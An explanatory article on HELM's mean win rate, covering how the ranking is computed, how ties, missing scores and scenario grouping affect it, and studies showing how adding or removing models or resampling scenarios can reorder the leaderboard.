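# HELM's mean win rate: how it ranks language models across test scenarios, and how far the ranking can be trusted

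## Why HELM needed one number, and why it chose the win rate

HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, is a large set of tests for language models. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released it in November 2022. HELM ranks models by their mean win rate. A model's win rate on a test is the share of the other models it outscores, and its mean win rate is the average of those shares over all the tests. A model with a mean win rate of 0.8 outscores four in five of the other models on average.

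HELM's developers were at first reluctant to endorse any single number, and the paper that introduced HELM left the question to future work. A year later, in December 2023, they launched a smaller benchmark called HELM Lite and gave their reasons for choosing the win rate.

Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards take no new evaluations. The models of 2022 and 2023 are far behind current ones, but their results are still useful for studying the ranking method. The team published every prompt and answer, so anyone can recompute the ranking.

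### What HELM tested

Before HELM, comparing two language models from their developers' papers was often impossible. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that the average model had published scores on only 17.9% of the tests they considered central. The original papers for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common. Even when two papers used the same dataset, the conditions could differ. On one test of common sense, some developers had trained their model further on the task and others had only prompted it.

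The Stanford group therefore ran new tests, the same ones in the same way, on 30 models from 12 organisations, which raised the coverage from 17.9% to 96.0%. This took 4,939 runs, about 12 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. Stanford HAI's *Language Models are Changing AI. We Need to Understand Them* (2022), the launch announcement, reports that a team of 50 worked on the project for a year.

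HELM calls each test a *scenario*. A scenario represents one possible use of a model and consists of a list of items, each with an input and one or more reference answers. In one item from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the model must choose the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state from anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. The first release had 16 core scenarios. Nine were question answering, two were retrieval (sorting web passages by their relevance to a query) and two were news summarisation. The other three were classifying the sentiment of film reviews, detecting toxic comments, and RAFT, a set of 11 varied classification tasks taken from real work. Another 26 scenarios tested particular skills and risks.

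A *metric* is the rule that turns a model's answers on a scenario into a score. HELM sorts its metrics into seven categories:

- accuracy;
- calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right;
- robustness to typing errors and similar noise;
- fairness, which includes whether accuracy holds up when the dialect changes;
- bias in how often the model's text mentions different social groups and what it associates with them;
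- toxicity of the text the model writes;
- efficiency.

HELM has 16 scenarios and 7 metric categories, which make 112 combinations for each model. It measured 98 of them. Most of the others made no sense, such as measuring toxicity when the model only picks an answer from a list.

HELM gave every model the same prompts, normally with five worked examples, but a win under those prompts does not establish which model is better at the task. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the Anthropic model scored 69.6% and Meta's OPT (175B) 30.9% when the prompt listed all the answer choices together. When HELM instead had each model rate the choices one at a time, with a correction for how likely each phrase was on its own, OPT led by 58.6% to 55.8%.

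### A table without a winner

Accuracy alone gives 16 columns of scores, and no model led in all of them. The model that came closest was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had the highest accuracy on all nine question-answering scenarios. The two summarisation scenarios went to TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA with 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University, was best on film reviews and on RAFT. These are some of the results that Liang and colleagues reported:

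| Scenario | Task | Metric | Highest score | Second highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | choose the sensible continuation | exact match | text-davinci-002, 81.5% | Cohere xlarge, 81.1% |
| MS MARCO (regular) | rank passages for a query | reciprocal rank | text-davinci-002, 39.8% | TNLG v2 (530B), 39.7% |
| XSUM | summarise a news article | ROUGE-2 | TNLG v2 (530B), 17.9 | OPT (175B), 15.6 |
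| IMDB | judge a film review | exact match | GLM-130B, 95.5% | GPT-NeoX (20B), 94.8% |
| CivilComments | spot toxic comments | exact match | text-davinci-002, 66.8% | three models near 61% |
| RAFT | assorted classification | exact match | GLM-130B, 85.8% | J1-Grande, 80.0% |

Counting first places would put text-davinci-002 at the top, with 12 of the 16, but would leave the other models almost unranked. The order behind it changed from scenario to scenario, and seven different models reached the top three on at least one question-answering scenario. Text-davinci-002 was also weak on some scenarios. On RAFT it scored 66.7%, below at least six other models, including OpenAI's older davinci.

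Each model's scores are hard to average across scenarios because HELM uses "accuracy" as an umbrella term for metrics with different scales. For classification it means exact match, the share of answers that are right. Several question-answering scenarios use F1, which gives partial credit when the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the reference. Retrieval metrics are higher when a model puts relevant passages near the top of the list, and ROUGE-2 counts the two-word sequences that a model's summary shares with a human one. The best model on XSUM scored 17.9, while random guessing would score about 50 on IMDB. The same difference in points can also be large in one scenario and small in another. TNLG v2's 2.3-point lead on XSUM was comfortable, since only one other model scored above 14, but on RAFT 2.3 points was less than half the gap between first and second place.

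Units and scales vary even more outside accuracy. Efficiency is measured in seconds, while lower scores are better for calibration error, bias and toxicity. Five models, including GLM-130B, are also missing scores for HellaSwag and one of the retrieval scenarios because they could not supply the probabilities those scenarios required.

### Head-to-head comparisons in the 2022 paper

Liang and colleagues avoided the problem of differing units by using only the order of the models' scores. For a given metric category, they compared each model with every other model on every core scenario and recorded how often it had the higher score. A model with the highest score on every scenario would get 1.0, and a model at 0.5 would have an even chance of outscoring a random rival on a random scenario. (The next section gives the formula.) The size of a lead doesn't matter, so text-davinci-002 got the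 same credit over the runner-up for leading by 0.4 points on HellaSwag as for leading by more than 25 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

On accuracy, text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons. TNLG v2 came second, and the Anthropic model came third with 52 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as TNLG v2. The researchers took this as evidence that instruction tuning helps, because text-davinci-002 and the Anthropic model both had it and the only other models that did were some smaller OpenAI ones. Instruction tuning trains a model further, using human feedback, to follow instructions.

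The win rates also showed a link between size and accuracy that the raw scores had hidden. On individual scenarios, a model's size was a poor guide to its accuracy when comparing models from different developers. But all ten models that won clearly more than half of their comparisons had more than 50 billion parameters. Above that threshold, size mattered less, and two of the largest models in the group, BLOOM and J1-Jumbo, had its lowest win rates. The one large model to miss the group was Yandex's YaLM, which had 100 billion parameters and a win rate below 25%, perhaps because much of its training text was Russian. Within any one developer's family of models, the larger model always had the higher win rate.

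The paper has six such rankings, one for each metric category except efficiency, which the researchers left out because they saw no meaning in ranking models by speed without considering the quality of their answers. The rankings for accuracy, robustness and fairness look much alike, though BLOOM ranked noticeably higher on robustness and fairness than on accuracy. The rankings for bias and toxicity look quite different. T0++, a model from the BigScience project, was the most toxic in head-to-head comparison but one of the three with the least gender bias. OpenAI's davinci was among the four most biased and among the less toxic. Combining the six rankings into one would have required deciding how much weight to give bias relative to toxicity.

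Liang and colleagues declined to decide which model was better overall. In discussing the limits of HELM's design, they pointed out that one model is strictly better than another only if it does better on every metric in every scenario. With tests this broad, each model is nearly always ahead somewhere. Calling one better therefore means judging, openly or not, which circumstances count for more, and different users have good reason to judge differently. For example, a company that wants to run a model on mobile phones should give more weight to efficiency. Liang and colleagues doubted that any one way of combining the results could suit everybody's preferences and values in every situation.

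Holistic Evaluation of Language Models does not reject single-number scores. It acknowledges that a matrix of results for every model could overload the people meant to use it, and it compares single-number metrics to gross domestic product and calories, which are crude but still useful. It leaves the choice of a single number to future work, even a single number for each metric. This is odd, because a win rate for accuracy is a single number for one metric. When comparing open, limited-access and closed models, the paper uses accuracy win rates to identify the generally most accurate model of each kind. It thus uses the win rate as a convenient way to describe the results, without recommending it as a score.

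### The choice in HELM Lite

The recommendation came with a second, smaller benchmark, *HELM Lite*. Liang, Mai and colleagues described the original, which they renamed HELM Classic, as elegant and comprehensive but "quite heavyweight". They dropped calibration because many newer models no longer exposed their probabilities, and they dropped the tests with altered inputs because robustness and fairness had followed accuracy closely in the 2022 results. They also removed retrieval, which was too expensive to run, and planned a separate benchmark for safety. They added medicine, law and translation. The resulting benchmark tested only capability, with one default accuracy metric for each scenario.

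This removed half of the difficulty that the 2022 paper had raised. Toxicity was no longer in the table, so nobody had to weigh it against accuracy. The scenarios still had to be weighed against one another, and their scores came in different units: exact match for the multiple-choice scenarios, F1 for some of the short answers, and BLEU-4 for translation, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation.

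Liang and colleagues considered two ways to combine these scores. They noted that a plain average is easy to understand and means something by itself, but they considered averaging different metrics "dubious semantically". It is hard to say what a mix of BLEU points and percentages of correct exam answers measures. They chose the mean win rate because it keeps its meaning when scales and units differ. It uses only whether one model scored higher than another on each test, so results on translation and law can be combined whatever their units. A later Stanford CRFM leaderboard, HELM Arabic (December 2025), did report a mean score.

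The resulting table was at least as mixed as the one from 2022. GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate, but the post names a different model as best on each of six scenarios. GPT-4 led on legal reasoning and GPT-4 Turbo on medical exam questions. Yi (34B), a much smaller model from the Chinese company 01.AI, was best at answering questions about stories. Google's PaLM 2 led on questions from web searches when models were given the relevant passage, and Meta's Llama 2 (70B) led when they were not. Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, was best at translation. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4 overall, which the post attributes to its being worse at following instructions; HELM Lite marks down correct answers that are in the wrong format. The post warns readers not to read too much into the order.

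They also conceded that the win rate cannot be interpreted in isolation, because it depends on the *comparison set*, meaning all the models on the leaderboard against which a model's wins are counted. An exam score of 70% is the share of questions a model got right, whereas a mean win rate of 0.7 is meaningful only if the reader knows which models it beat, since a leaderboard can include very weak ones. The 2022 release included TNLG v2, with 530 billion parameters, but also OpenAI's ada, with 350 million, and Cohere's smallest model, with 410 million, so a score just above one half was a modest achievement. The top model in that release, text-davinci-002, had a win rate of 90%, but that figure does not carry over to HELM Lite, where the model is compared with GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 on a different set of scenarios.

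## Computing and reading the mean win rate

Anyone with HELM's table of scores can compute a mean win rate by hand. The table has one score for each model on each *subscenario*, which is one of the datasets that HELM groups into a scenario. In HELM Lite, for example, the MMLU scenario has five subscenarios, one for each exam subject, and translation has five, one for each source language. Each score is an average over many test items. The original HELM also averaged over three runs with different worked examples in the prompt, while HELM Lite has only one run.

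The calculation then takes four steps:

1. Average each model's subscenario scores to get one score per scenario.
2. Check which direction is better for the metric, and reverse the sign of the scores if lower is better.
3. On each scenario, count how many of the other models a model outscores, and divide by the number of other models. The result is its *scenario win rate*.
4. Average the scenario win rates over all the scenarios.

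In the 2022 paper's charts, a model wins whenever it has the higher value, even on calibration error, bias and toxicity, where lower is better. A high win rate is therefore bad in those three charts, and the better models are at the bottom. HELM Lite avoids the problem because higher is better on all its default metrics.

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, an IBM Research study of how much of HELM's computation is necessary, give the definition as a formula. In simpler notation, it is:

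$$\mathrm{MWR}(m) = \frac{1}{K_m} \sum_{S} \frac{1}{M - 1} \sum_{j \neq m} \mathbb{1}\big( x_S(m) > x_S(j) \big)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $m$ is the model whose mean win rate the formula gives.
- $M$ is the number of models in the comparison set, and $j$ is any of them other than $m$.
- $S$ is a scenario on which $m$ has a score, and $K_m$ is the number of such scenarios.
- $x_S(m)$ is the score of $m$ on $S$, averaged over the subscenarios.
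- $\sum$ adds up what follows it, over all the scenarios or all the other models.
- $\mathbb{1}(\ldots)$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

In the formula, the scores $x_S$ come from step 1, the sum over $j$ divided by $M - 1$ is step 3, and the sum over $S$ divided by $K_m$ is step 4. The formula omits step 2, so it works only if higher scores are better.

### A worked example

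Suppose a leaderboard has three models and three scenarios, each with a different metric:

| Metric | A's score | B's score | C's score | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| BLEU | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| **Mean win rate** | | | | **0.667** | **0.500** | **0.333** |

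On exact match, A outscores both other models and gets a win rate of 2/2, B outscores only C and gets 1/2, and C gets 0/2. A leads on only one scenario but ranks first overall because it is never last. C is last on two scenarios, by a wide margin on exact match, but its 0.03 lead on BLEU counts as much as B's 0.12 lead on F1.

Pooling all the comparisons gives the same result as long as every model has a score on every scenario. *InstructEval* (2023), a study of methods for choosing the instructions in a prompt, describes HELM's win rate this way, as the fraction of all head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. A wins four of its six comparisons, B three and C two.

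### The link to average rank

The mean win rate is a model's average rank on a different scale. If there are $M$ models and no ties, a model that ranks $r$-th on a scenario outscores the $M - r$ models below it, so its scenario win rate is $(M - r)/(M - 1)$. Averaging over the scenarios replaces $r$ with the mean rank $\bar{r}$:

$$\mathrm{MWR} = \frac{M - \bar{r}}{M - 1}$$

In the example, A ranks first, second and second, so its mean rank is 5/3 and its mean win rate is (3 − 5/3)/2, or 0.667. Ranking models by mean win rate therefore gives the same order as ranking them by mean rank.

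The mean win rate is also a form of the Borda count, as Perlitz and colleagues point out. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the $M$ candidates, giving 0 points to the last, 1 to the next one up, and so on up to $M - 1$ for the first. Here the scenarios are the voters and the models are the candidates. A gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points, B gets 3 and C gets 2. Dividing by the maximum of 6 gives the mean win rates in the table.

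Dividing by $M$ instead of $M - 1$ would shrink every mean win rate by the same factor, so the ranking would stay the same. However, a model that won every comparison would score below 1.0. With three models, it would score 0.667.

The models' mean win rates always average 0.5 if there are no ties or missing scores, because each comparison of two models on a scenario gives one a win and the other a loss. One model's mean win rate can therefore rise only if another's falls. If every model on a leaderboard improved by the same amount on every scenario, no mean win rate would change.

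### What a given value means

A mean win rate of 1.0 means first place on every scenario, and 0 means last place on every one. A model at 0.5 has a mean rank in the middle, but it may not rank in the middle on any single scenario. In the example, B has 0.5 because it came second, first and last.

A win rate is often easier to interpret as a mean rank. The 2022 release had 30 models, so a win rate of 0.9 corresponds to a mean rank of 30 − 0.9 × 29, or 3.9, ignoring the few missing scores. Text-davinci-002's win rate was slightly above 0.9. It ranked first on 12 of the 16 scenarios, which contributed 0.75 to its win rate, so on the other four it must have outscored a little over 60% of its rivals on average. A model can therefore have a win rate of 0.9 with quite ordinary results on a quarter of the scenarios.

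Small differences in win rate can come from few comparisons. With 30 models and 16 scenarios, each model takes part in 464 comparisons, and one more win adds about 0.002. Two models 0.01 apart differ by about five wins, each of which may rest on a tiny difference in score.

A value of 0.8 can also mean different things on different leaderboards. It corresponds to a mean rank of 3 among 11 models and a mean rank of 7 among the 31 models listed for HELM Lite. Dividing by the number of rivals makes leaderboards of different sizes look comparable, but it does not adjust for how strong the rivals are.

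The same problem arises on a single leaderboard when models are added. Version 0.2.2 of HELM, which Perlitz and colleagues used, had results for 37 models, and the next version added seven more. Without any change in its own answers, a model with a mean win rate of 0.80 among the 37 would have dropped to 0.67 if all seven new models had outscored it in every scenario, or risen to 0.83 if it had outscored all of them. New models can even reverse the order of two older ones, which the next section examines.

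A mean win rate should therefore be reported with the version of the leaderboard it was computed on. HELM's own procedure for ranking a new model, described in Stanford CRFM's *Get Your Model's Leaderboard Rank*, has the user download the existing results for a named version, which fixes the set of models the new one is compared against.

### Ties

The formula counts a win only if a model's score is strictly higher, so when two models tie, neither gets a win. Suppose A had scored 0.65 on exact match, the same as B. Both would outscore only C and get a win rate of 0.5 on that scenario. A's mean win rate would fall from 0.667 to 0.500, the same as B's, and the average over the three models would fall below 0.5.

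The usual alternative is to count a tie as half a win for each model. Evalica, a software library that computes rankings from pairwise comparisons, does this by default. A and B would then each get 0.75 on exact match and 0.583 overall, and the average over all three models would stay at 0.5. The link to mean rank also still holds if tied models each get the average of the places they occupy.

Ties are rare for metrics such as F1 and BLEU, which can take very many values, but the 2022 results include an extreme case. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, Liang and colleagues found that 27 of the 30 models had the same score, 0.667, for bias in how often their answers mentioned different racial groups. The other three scored lower, which is better. If the higher value wins, each tied model beats three of its 29 rivals and has a win rate of 0.10 under the strict rule, or 0.55 if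 ties count as half.

Rounding can also create ties that are not in the full data, so someone who recomputes the ranking from scores printed to one decimal place may get slightly different win rates.

### Missing scores

A model's mean win rate leaves out any scenario on which the model has no score, so a model can rank higher because it lacks a result where it would have done badly. In an example from Perlitz and colleagues, one model has win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three scenarios, and another has 0.8 on all three. The first model averages 0.6 and ranks below the second, but if its last result is missing, it averages 0.9 and ranks above the second.

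A missing result matters less when there are more scenarios. With 16 scenarios, a model with a win rate of 0.9 on 15 of them and 0 on the last would have a mean win rate of 0.84, or 0.90 if the last result were missing. That difference is still enough to move a model several places where mean win rates are close. The 2022 release was missing about 19 results among its 480 combinations of model and core scenario. Most models were unaffected, but five, including GLM-130B, could not run HellaSwag and one of the retrieval scenarios, so they had at most 14 scenarios to average.

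The formula does not specify how to count a rival that has no score on a scenario. Suppose C had no BLEU score in the worked example. A would still outscore B on that scenario. If C still counts as a rival that A has not outscored, A gets 1/2 on BLEU and its mean win rate remains 0.667. If C is left out, A gets 1/1 and its mean win rate rises to 0.833. Leaving C out and pooling A's comparisons across all scenarios gives 0.8, because A wins four out of five.

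A stricter rule is to use only the scenarios on which every model has a score. MedARC's tool for comparing models on medical benchmarks does this by default, according to its guide, *Computing Win Rates*. The rule prevents a model from gaining an advantage through missing results, but it drops a scenario for all models if any model lacks a score on it. In the 2022 release, it would have removed HellaSwag.

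MedARC describes its calculation as "HELM-style", but its win rate reflects the size of a model's lead, which HELM's ignores. MedARC compares two models question by question, counts ties as half, and by default gives larger datasets more weight. If A answers 70% of a set of questions correctly and B answers 65%, A gets a win rate of 0.525 against B. Under HELM's definition, A wins the scenario and gets 1.

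### Grouping datasets into scenarios

Each scenario has equal weight in the mean win rate, however many subscenarios it contains, so how datasets are grouped into scenarios can change which model ranks higher. Perlitz and colleagues illustrate this with two models and four datasets. The first model scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the second scores 0, 0, 1 and 1. If each dataset is a separate scenario, both models have a mean win rate of 0.5. If the first two datasets form one scenario, the first model wins one scenario of the three and the second wins two. Perlitz and colleagues name the first model as the better one here, but the second has more wins. Merging the last two datasets instead would put the first model ahead.

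Grouping also makes the size of a lead matter. HELM uses only the order of the models when it combines scenarios, but it averages the scores themselves within a scenario. Suppose one model is 10 BLEU points better than another at translating from Hindi and 2 points worse on each of the other four languages. Its average is 0.4 points higher, so it wins the translation scenario. If each language were a separate scenario, it would lose four out of five.

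Grouping stops one skill from dominating the result merely because it has many datasets. Perlitz and colleagues count 40 subscenarios in HELM's 16 core scenarios. RAFT's 11 classification tasks together carry one-sixteenth of the weight, but would carry more than a quarter if every subscenario counted equally.

That argument assumes that the datasets in a scenario test much the same thing. Perlitz and colleagues compared how each subscenario ranked the models and found that rankings from the same scenario agreed no more closely than rankings from different scenarios. They also noted that HELM's separate question-answering scenarios seem more alike than the subjects within MMLU, which cover distinct topics. Some scenarios, such as RAFT, simply keep the grouping of an earlier benchmark. Perlitz and colleagues recommend computing the overall figure directly from the subscenarios and reporting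 the scenario averages separately.

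## Testing whether the ranking is stable

A mean-win-rate ranking of models can change order when other models join or leave the leaderboard, or when the designers choose different scenarios. Anyone with the published scores can check how much a ranking depends on each of these.

### How a third model reorders two others

Suppose X and Y are on a leaderboard with no missing scores, and a new model, Z, joins it. Both now have one more rival, so the order of X and Y depends only on their total wins. X gains a win on every scenario where it outscores Z, and so does Y. If $w(X, Z)$ is the number of scenarios on which X outscores Z, then:

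$$\text{change in X's lead over Y} = w(X, Z) - w(Y, Z)$$

Adding a model Z to the comparison changes the difference in wins between X and Y only through scenarios where Z's score falls between theirs. If X and Y both outscore Z on every scenario, they gain the same number of wins and their order stays the same. Their order also stays the same if Z outscores both on every scenario, because neither gains a win.

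A slightly weaker copy of X does this often. X outscores the copy on every scenario. If the copy is close enough to X, Y outscores it only where Y also outscores X. Each such copy therefore adds one win to X's lead over Y for every scenario on which X outscores Y.

Perlitz and colleagues give an example with three scenarios. One model scores 10 on all of them, and the other scores 12, 12 and 8. They consider the second clearly better, and it wins two scenarios out of three. They then add a model that scores 9 on everything, which is worse than the first model throughout but beats the second on the last scenario:

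| Scores | Only these two models | One model with 9, 9, 9 added | Two such models added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 12, 12, 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first added model produces a tie, and the second puts the weaker of the original two ahead.

### Removing one model from HELM

HELM version 0.2.2 had 37 models, and the two ranked highest were text-davinci-002 and Cohere XXL. Perlitz and colleagues found that these two swapped places depending on whether the comparison set included Cohere Medium, a weaker model from the same developer as XXL.

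If no scores are missing, removing one model from the leaderboard can reorder two others only if their mean win rates differ by at most $1/(M-1)$, where $M$ is the number of models before the removal. This is because the removed model contributes at most one win per scenario to either one's lead over the other. With 37 models, the limit is 0.028.

Perlitz and colleagues argue that we should expect such swaps, because developers usually release a model in several sizes. These versions have similar training and strengths, and the largest tends to be best at everything. A developer with many models on the leaderboard can therefore unintentionally give its largest one an advantage.

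A developer could also do this deliberately by submitting many near-copies of a model, each giving one wrong sentence in every scenario. Perlitz and colleagues describe this tactic but do not expect anyone to try it. The number of copies needed depends on how many wins the model trails the leader by and on how many scenarios it outscores the leader. If it trails by 5 wins and outscores the leader on 6 scenarios, one close copy is enough. On the 37-model leaderboard, a model with a mean win rate of 0.5 would be about 230 wins behind a leader at 0.9. If it outscored that leader on only two scenarios, it would need more than 100 copies, which would be easy to notice.

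The mean win rate is harder to exploit than a mean score by training a model on the test data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model first, assuming that the model then came top on each of them. In HELM's results for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, the median model needed 44.5 subjects (78%) under the mean win rate, but only 16 (28%) under a mean score. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 difficult tasks with results for 4,507 models, the medians were 22 and 13 tasks. Under a mean score, a near-perfect result on one subject can make up for deficits on several others, but the mean win rate doesn't depend on the size of a lead.

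### Choosing different scenarios

HELM's designers could reasonably have chosen a different set of 16 core scenarios. To estimate how much that would have mattered, Perlitz and colleagues used a bootstrap: they drew 16 scenarios at random from the existing 16, allowing repeats, and recomputed the mean win rates. They did this 1,000 times. A typical draw leaves out five or six scenarios and counts some of the others more than once.

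They measured how many pairs of models changed order compared with the original leaderboard, how often the top two swapped places, and how far the mean win rates moved. To avoid depending on one pair of leaders, they repeated the top-two test after removing the leader, five times in all.

Reliability was low on all three measures. Perlitz and colleagues concluded that a different choice of scenarios would quite likely have changed HELM's ranking, scores and winners. Using fewer scenarios made the results much less reliable, so dropping scenarios is a poor way to save money.

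The choice of test questions within each scenario mattered much less. The ranking was nearly the same with a tenth of the questions. But even with all of them, neighbouring models often swapped places when Perlitz and colleagues redrew the questions, and they called it "pointless" to discuss which model was top of HELM. Models two places apart swapped less often, with an average rate below 5% even when using a quarter of the full computation.

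Counting each subscenario separately, instead of grouping subscenarios into scenarios, made the order of the leading models more stable. The error rate for pairs of top models, which is how often they swapped places, fell from 22% to 14%. The comparison used resampled test questions but the same scenarios, so it does not show that the ranking would hold for a different choice of tasks.

The bootstrap treats the 16 scenarios as a sample from a larger pool of equally good ones. Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap would be a poor test if the scenarios covered every known capability or followed from a theory of what to measure. HELM's scenarios are closer to a sample, and its developers changed several for HELM Lite.

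### Arrow's theorem

The mean win rate's dependence on other models is an example of a general problem with combining rankings. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied the theorem to benchmarks, with models as candidates and scenarios as voters. It covers *ordinal aggregation*, which combines results using only the order of the models on each scenario. The conditions are:

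- **Non-dictatorship:** no single scenario settles the order of every pair of models regardless of the others.
- **Pareto efficiency:** a model that outscores another on every scenario ranks above it.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of two models depends only on how they compare with each other on each scenario, and not on which other models are in the comparison set.
- **Universality:** the method produces a ranking for any possible combination of results, with at least three models and three scenarios.

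The mean win rate fails the third condition. Zhang and Hardt illustrate this with nine scenarios and three models, here called P, Q and R. A fourth model, N, then joins without changing the order of the first three on any scenario:

| Scenarios | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, N, R |
| 5 to 7 | Q, R, P | Q, N, R, P |
| 8 and 9 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, N |
| **Total wins** | P 10, Q 10, R 7 | P 16, Q 19, R 9, N 10 |

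P and Q are tied before the new model is added. Q outscores the new model on all nine scenarios, while P outscores it on only six, so Q moves three wins ahead. Zhang and Hardt include the model itself when they divide by the number of models, so the new win rates are 16/36 for P and 19/36 for Q. The paper prints 17/36 for P, an error that does not affect the order. The new model only breaks a tie here, but the earlier example with two added models shows a full reversal.

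Comparing the models two at a time does not avoid the problem, because the results do not produce a ranking. P outscores Q on six of the nine scenarios, Q outscores R on seven, and R outscores P on five, so each model beats one of the others and loses to the other.

A benchmark may not need universality, because real results are not arbitrary. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) identify patterns in the results under which direct comparisons always give a consistent ranking. They tested small groups of models on HELM's MMLU results. Within each subject, they treated metrics such as accuracy and speed as the voters. Direct comparisons gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random orders.

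In the same study, the researchers ranked the 15 most accurate models on each of 57 subjects by their average place on accuracy, speed and length of output. Adding one more model changed the order of at least one pair of the original 15 in 44 subjects. In world history, adding a version of Llama 2 less accurate than all 15 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth. These rankings combined only three metrics, which often conflict, so the 44-of-57 result does not apply to HELM's mean win rate across 16 scenarios.

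### Searching for the most disruptive set of models

Arrow's theorem shows that reversals are possible, but not how large they can be. To measure their size, Zhang and Hardt tested eleven leaderboards that use win rates. Three came from HELM and covered accuracy, robustness and fairness. Seven came from HEIM, a related benchmark for image generators, and one came from BigCode, which tests programming.

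For each leaderboard, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top 20% of models only against one another. They then searched the remaining 80% for the subset that most changed that order when added. The HELM accuracy leaderboard had 67 models and 16 scenarios, so the top group had 13 models and the search could add any combination of the other 54. There are about 18 quadrillion combinations, too many to try them all, so they used an approximate search, which may have missed the subset that changes the order most.

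Two measures describe how much the ranking changed. The first, a version of Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of models in the top group that change order, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete reversal. The second, the maximum rank change, is the largest number of places any one model moves, divided by the largest move possible.

Zhang and Hardt give HELM accuracy as an example of a leaderboard where the top 13 models, including Llama 2 (70B) and text-davinci-002, changed rank significantly. More than half of the eleven leaderboards had a maximum rank change of at least 0.5, which would be a move of six places in a group of 13. The HEIM leaderboards had only 26 models each, so their top groups had about five, and 0.5 means a move of two places. On one HEIM leaderboard, which scores the aesthetics of images automatically, τ also reached 0.4, meaning that about four in ten pairs of models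 changed order.

Zhang and Hardt also tested whether leaderboards with more diverse tasks are less stable. They measured diversity on a scale where 0 means that every task ranks the models identically and values near 1 mean that the rankings are as mixed as random ones. Diversity had a correlation of 0.61 with τ and 0.50 with the maximum rank change. Some link between diversity and instability follows from how mean win rate is calculated. If model X outscores model Y on every scenario, adding another model can't put Y ahead, so two models can swap places only if each outscores the other on some scenarios.

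The strength of the link is uncertain because there are only eleven real leaderboards, and ten of them come from two projects that reuse the same models. Many scores were also missing. To measure diversity, Zhang and Hardt filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which they suggest may have weakened the correlations.

The search also does not estimate how much a ranking shifts in ordinary use. Developers do not choose which models to release in order to change the top of HELM's ranking, and a leaderboard normally keeps its weaker models instead of including only those that change the ranking most. The results are best read as a warning that a selective comparison set can change the ranking. The swap that Perlitz and colleagues found is better evidence about ordinary use because it took only one model that was already on the leaderboard.

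### Checks to run on a leaderboard

A reader who has the table of scores can run three checks without testing any model again.

One way to test the ranking's stability is to drop each model in turn, recompute the ranking, and note which of the remaining pairs change order. The test should also drop each developer's whole family of models, because closely related models have the most effect. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) ran a similar check on leaderboards built from people's preferences between two models' answers, and found that 42% of the models it examined ranked at least one place higher because of a single other model.

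One way to test the ranking is to resample the scenarios 1,000 times. Each sample has as many scenarios as the leaderboard, with repeats allowed, and each model's score is the average of its win rates on those scenarios. The win rates for each scenario do not need recalculating because the models being compared stay the same.

The results should include, for each model, the range that contains its rank in 95% of the draws. For two models of particular interest, they should also include the share of draws in which each ranks above the other.

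The worked example in the previous section is small enough to check every possible resample. Models A, B and C had mean win rates of 0.667, 0.500 and 0.333 on three scenarios, and there are 27 equally likely ways to draw three scenarios from those three with replacement. A comes first alone in 13 draws, B in seven and C in four, while A and C tie for first in the other three. So A leads on the published figures but comes first alone in less than half of the draws. A always finishes first or second, while B and C can each finish anywhere from first to third.

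When models' ranges overlap heavily, it is more accurate to put them in the same tier than to number them. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) recommends both tiers and ranges, because luck in the choice of tasks usually inflates the first-place model's lead. It estimates that halving this inflation takes about four times as many tasks, which for HELM would mean 64 scenarios instead of 16.

The Python package BenchBench implements Zhang and Hardt's search. It includes the HELM accuracy data, and readers can also use it on their own tables. Because the search looks for the most disruptive set of models, its result is best reported alongside the effect of dropping one model at a time.

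## Choosing between the mean win rate and other ways to rank

The main alternative to the mean win rate is the *mean score*, the average of a model's raw or rescaled scores across the scenarios. Zhang and Hardt call this *cardinal aggregation* because it uses the sizes of the scores and not only their order. Other options are to count wins against a fixed set of models or to use a different voting rule.

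### Averaging the scores

In the worked example with models A, B and C, A ranks first by mean win rate, but B ranks first by mean score, with 0.497 to A's 0.483. A outscores B by 0.05 on exact match and 0.03 on BLEU, but B outscores A by 0.12 on F1, which is more than A's two leads combined.

The mean win rate discards this information, and *InstructEval* rejects win rates because they hide how large the differences are, which makes broad trends hard to see. Averages can also show progress, since they rise when every model improves. When models are ranked by average, adding a new model cannot change the order of two old ones, because each model's average depends only on its own scores.

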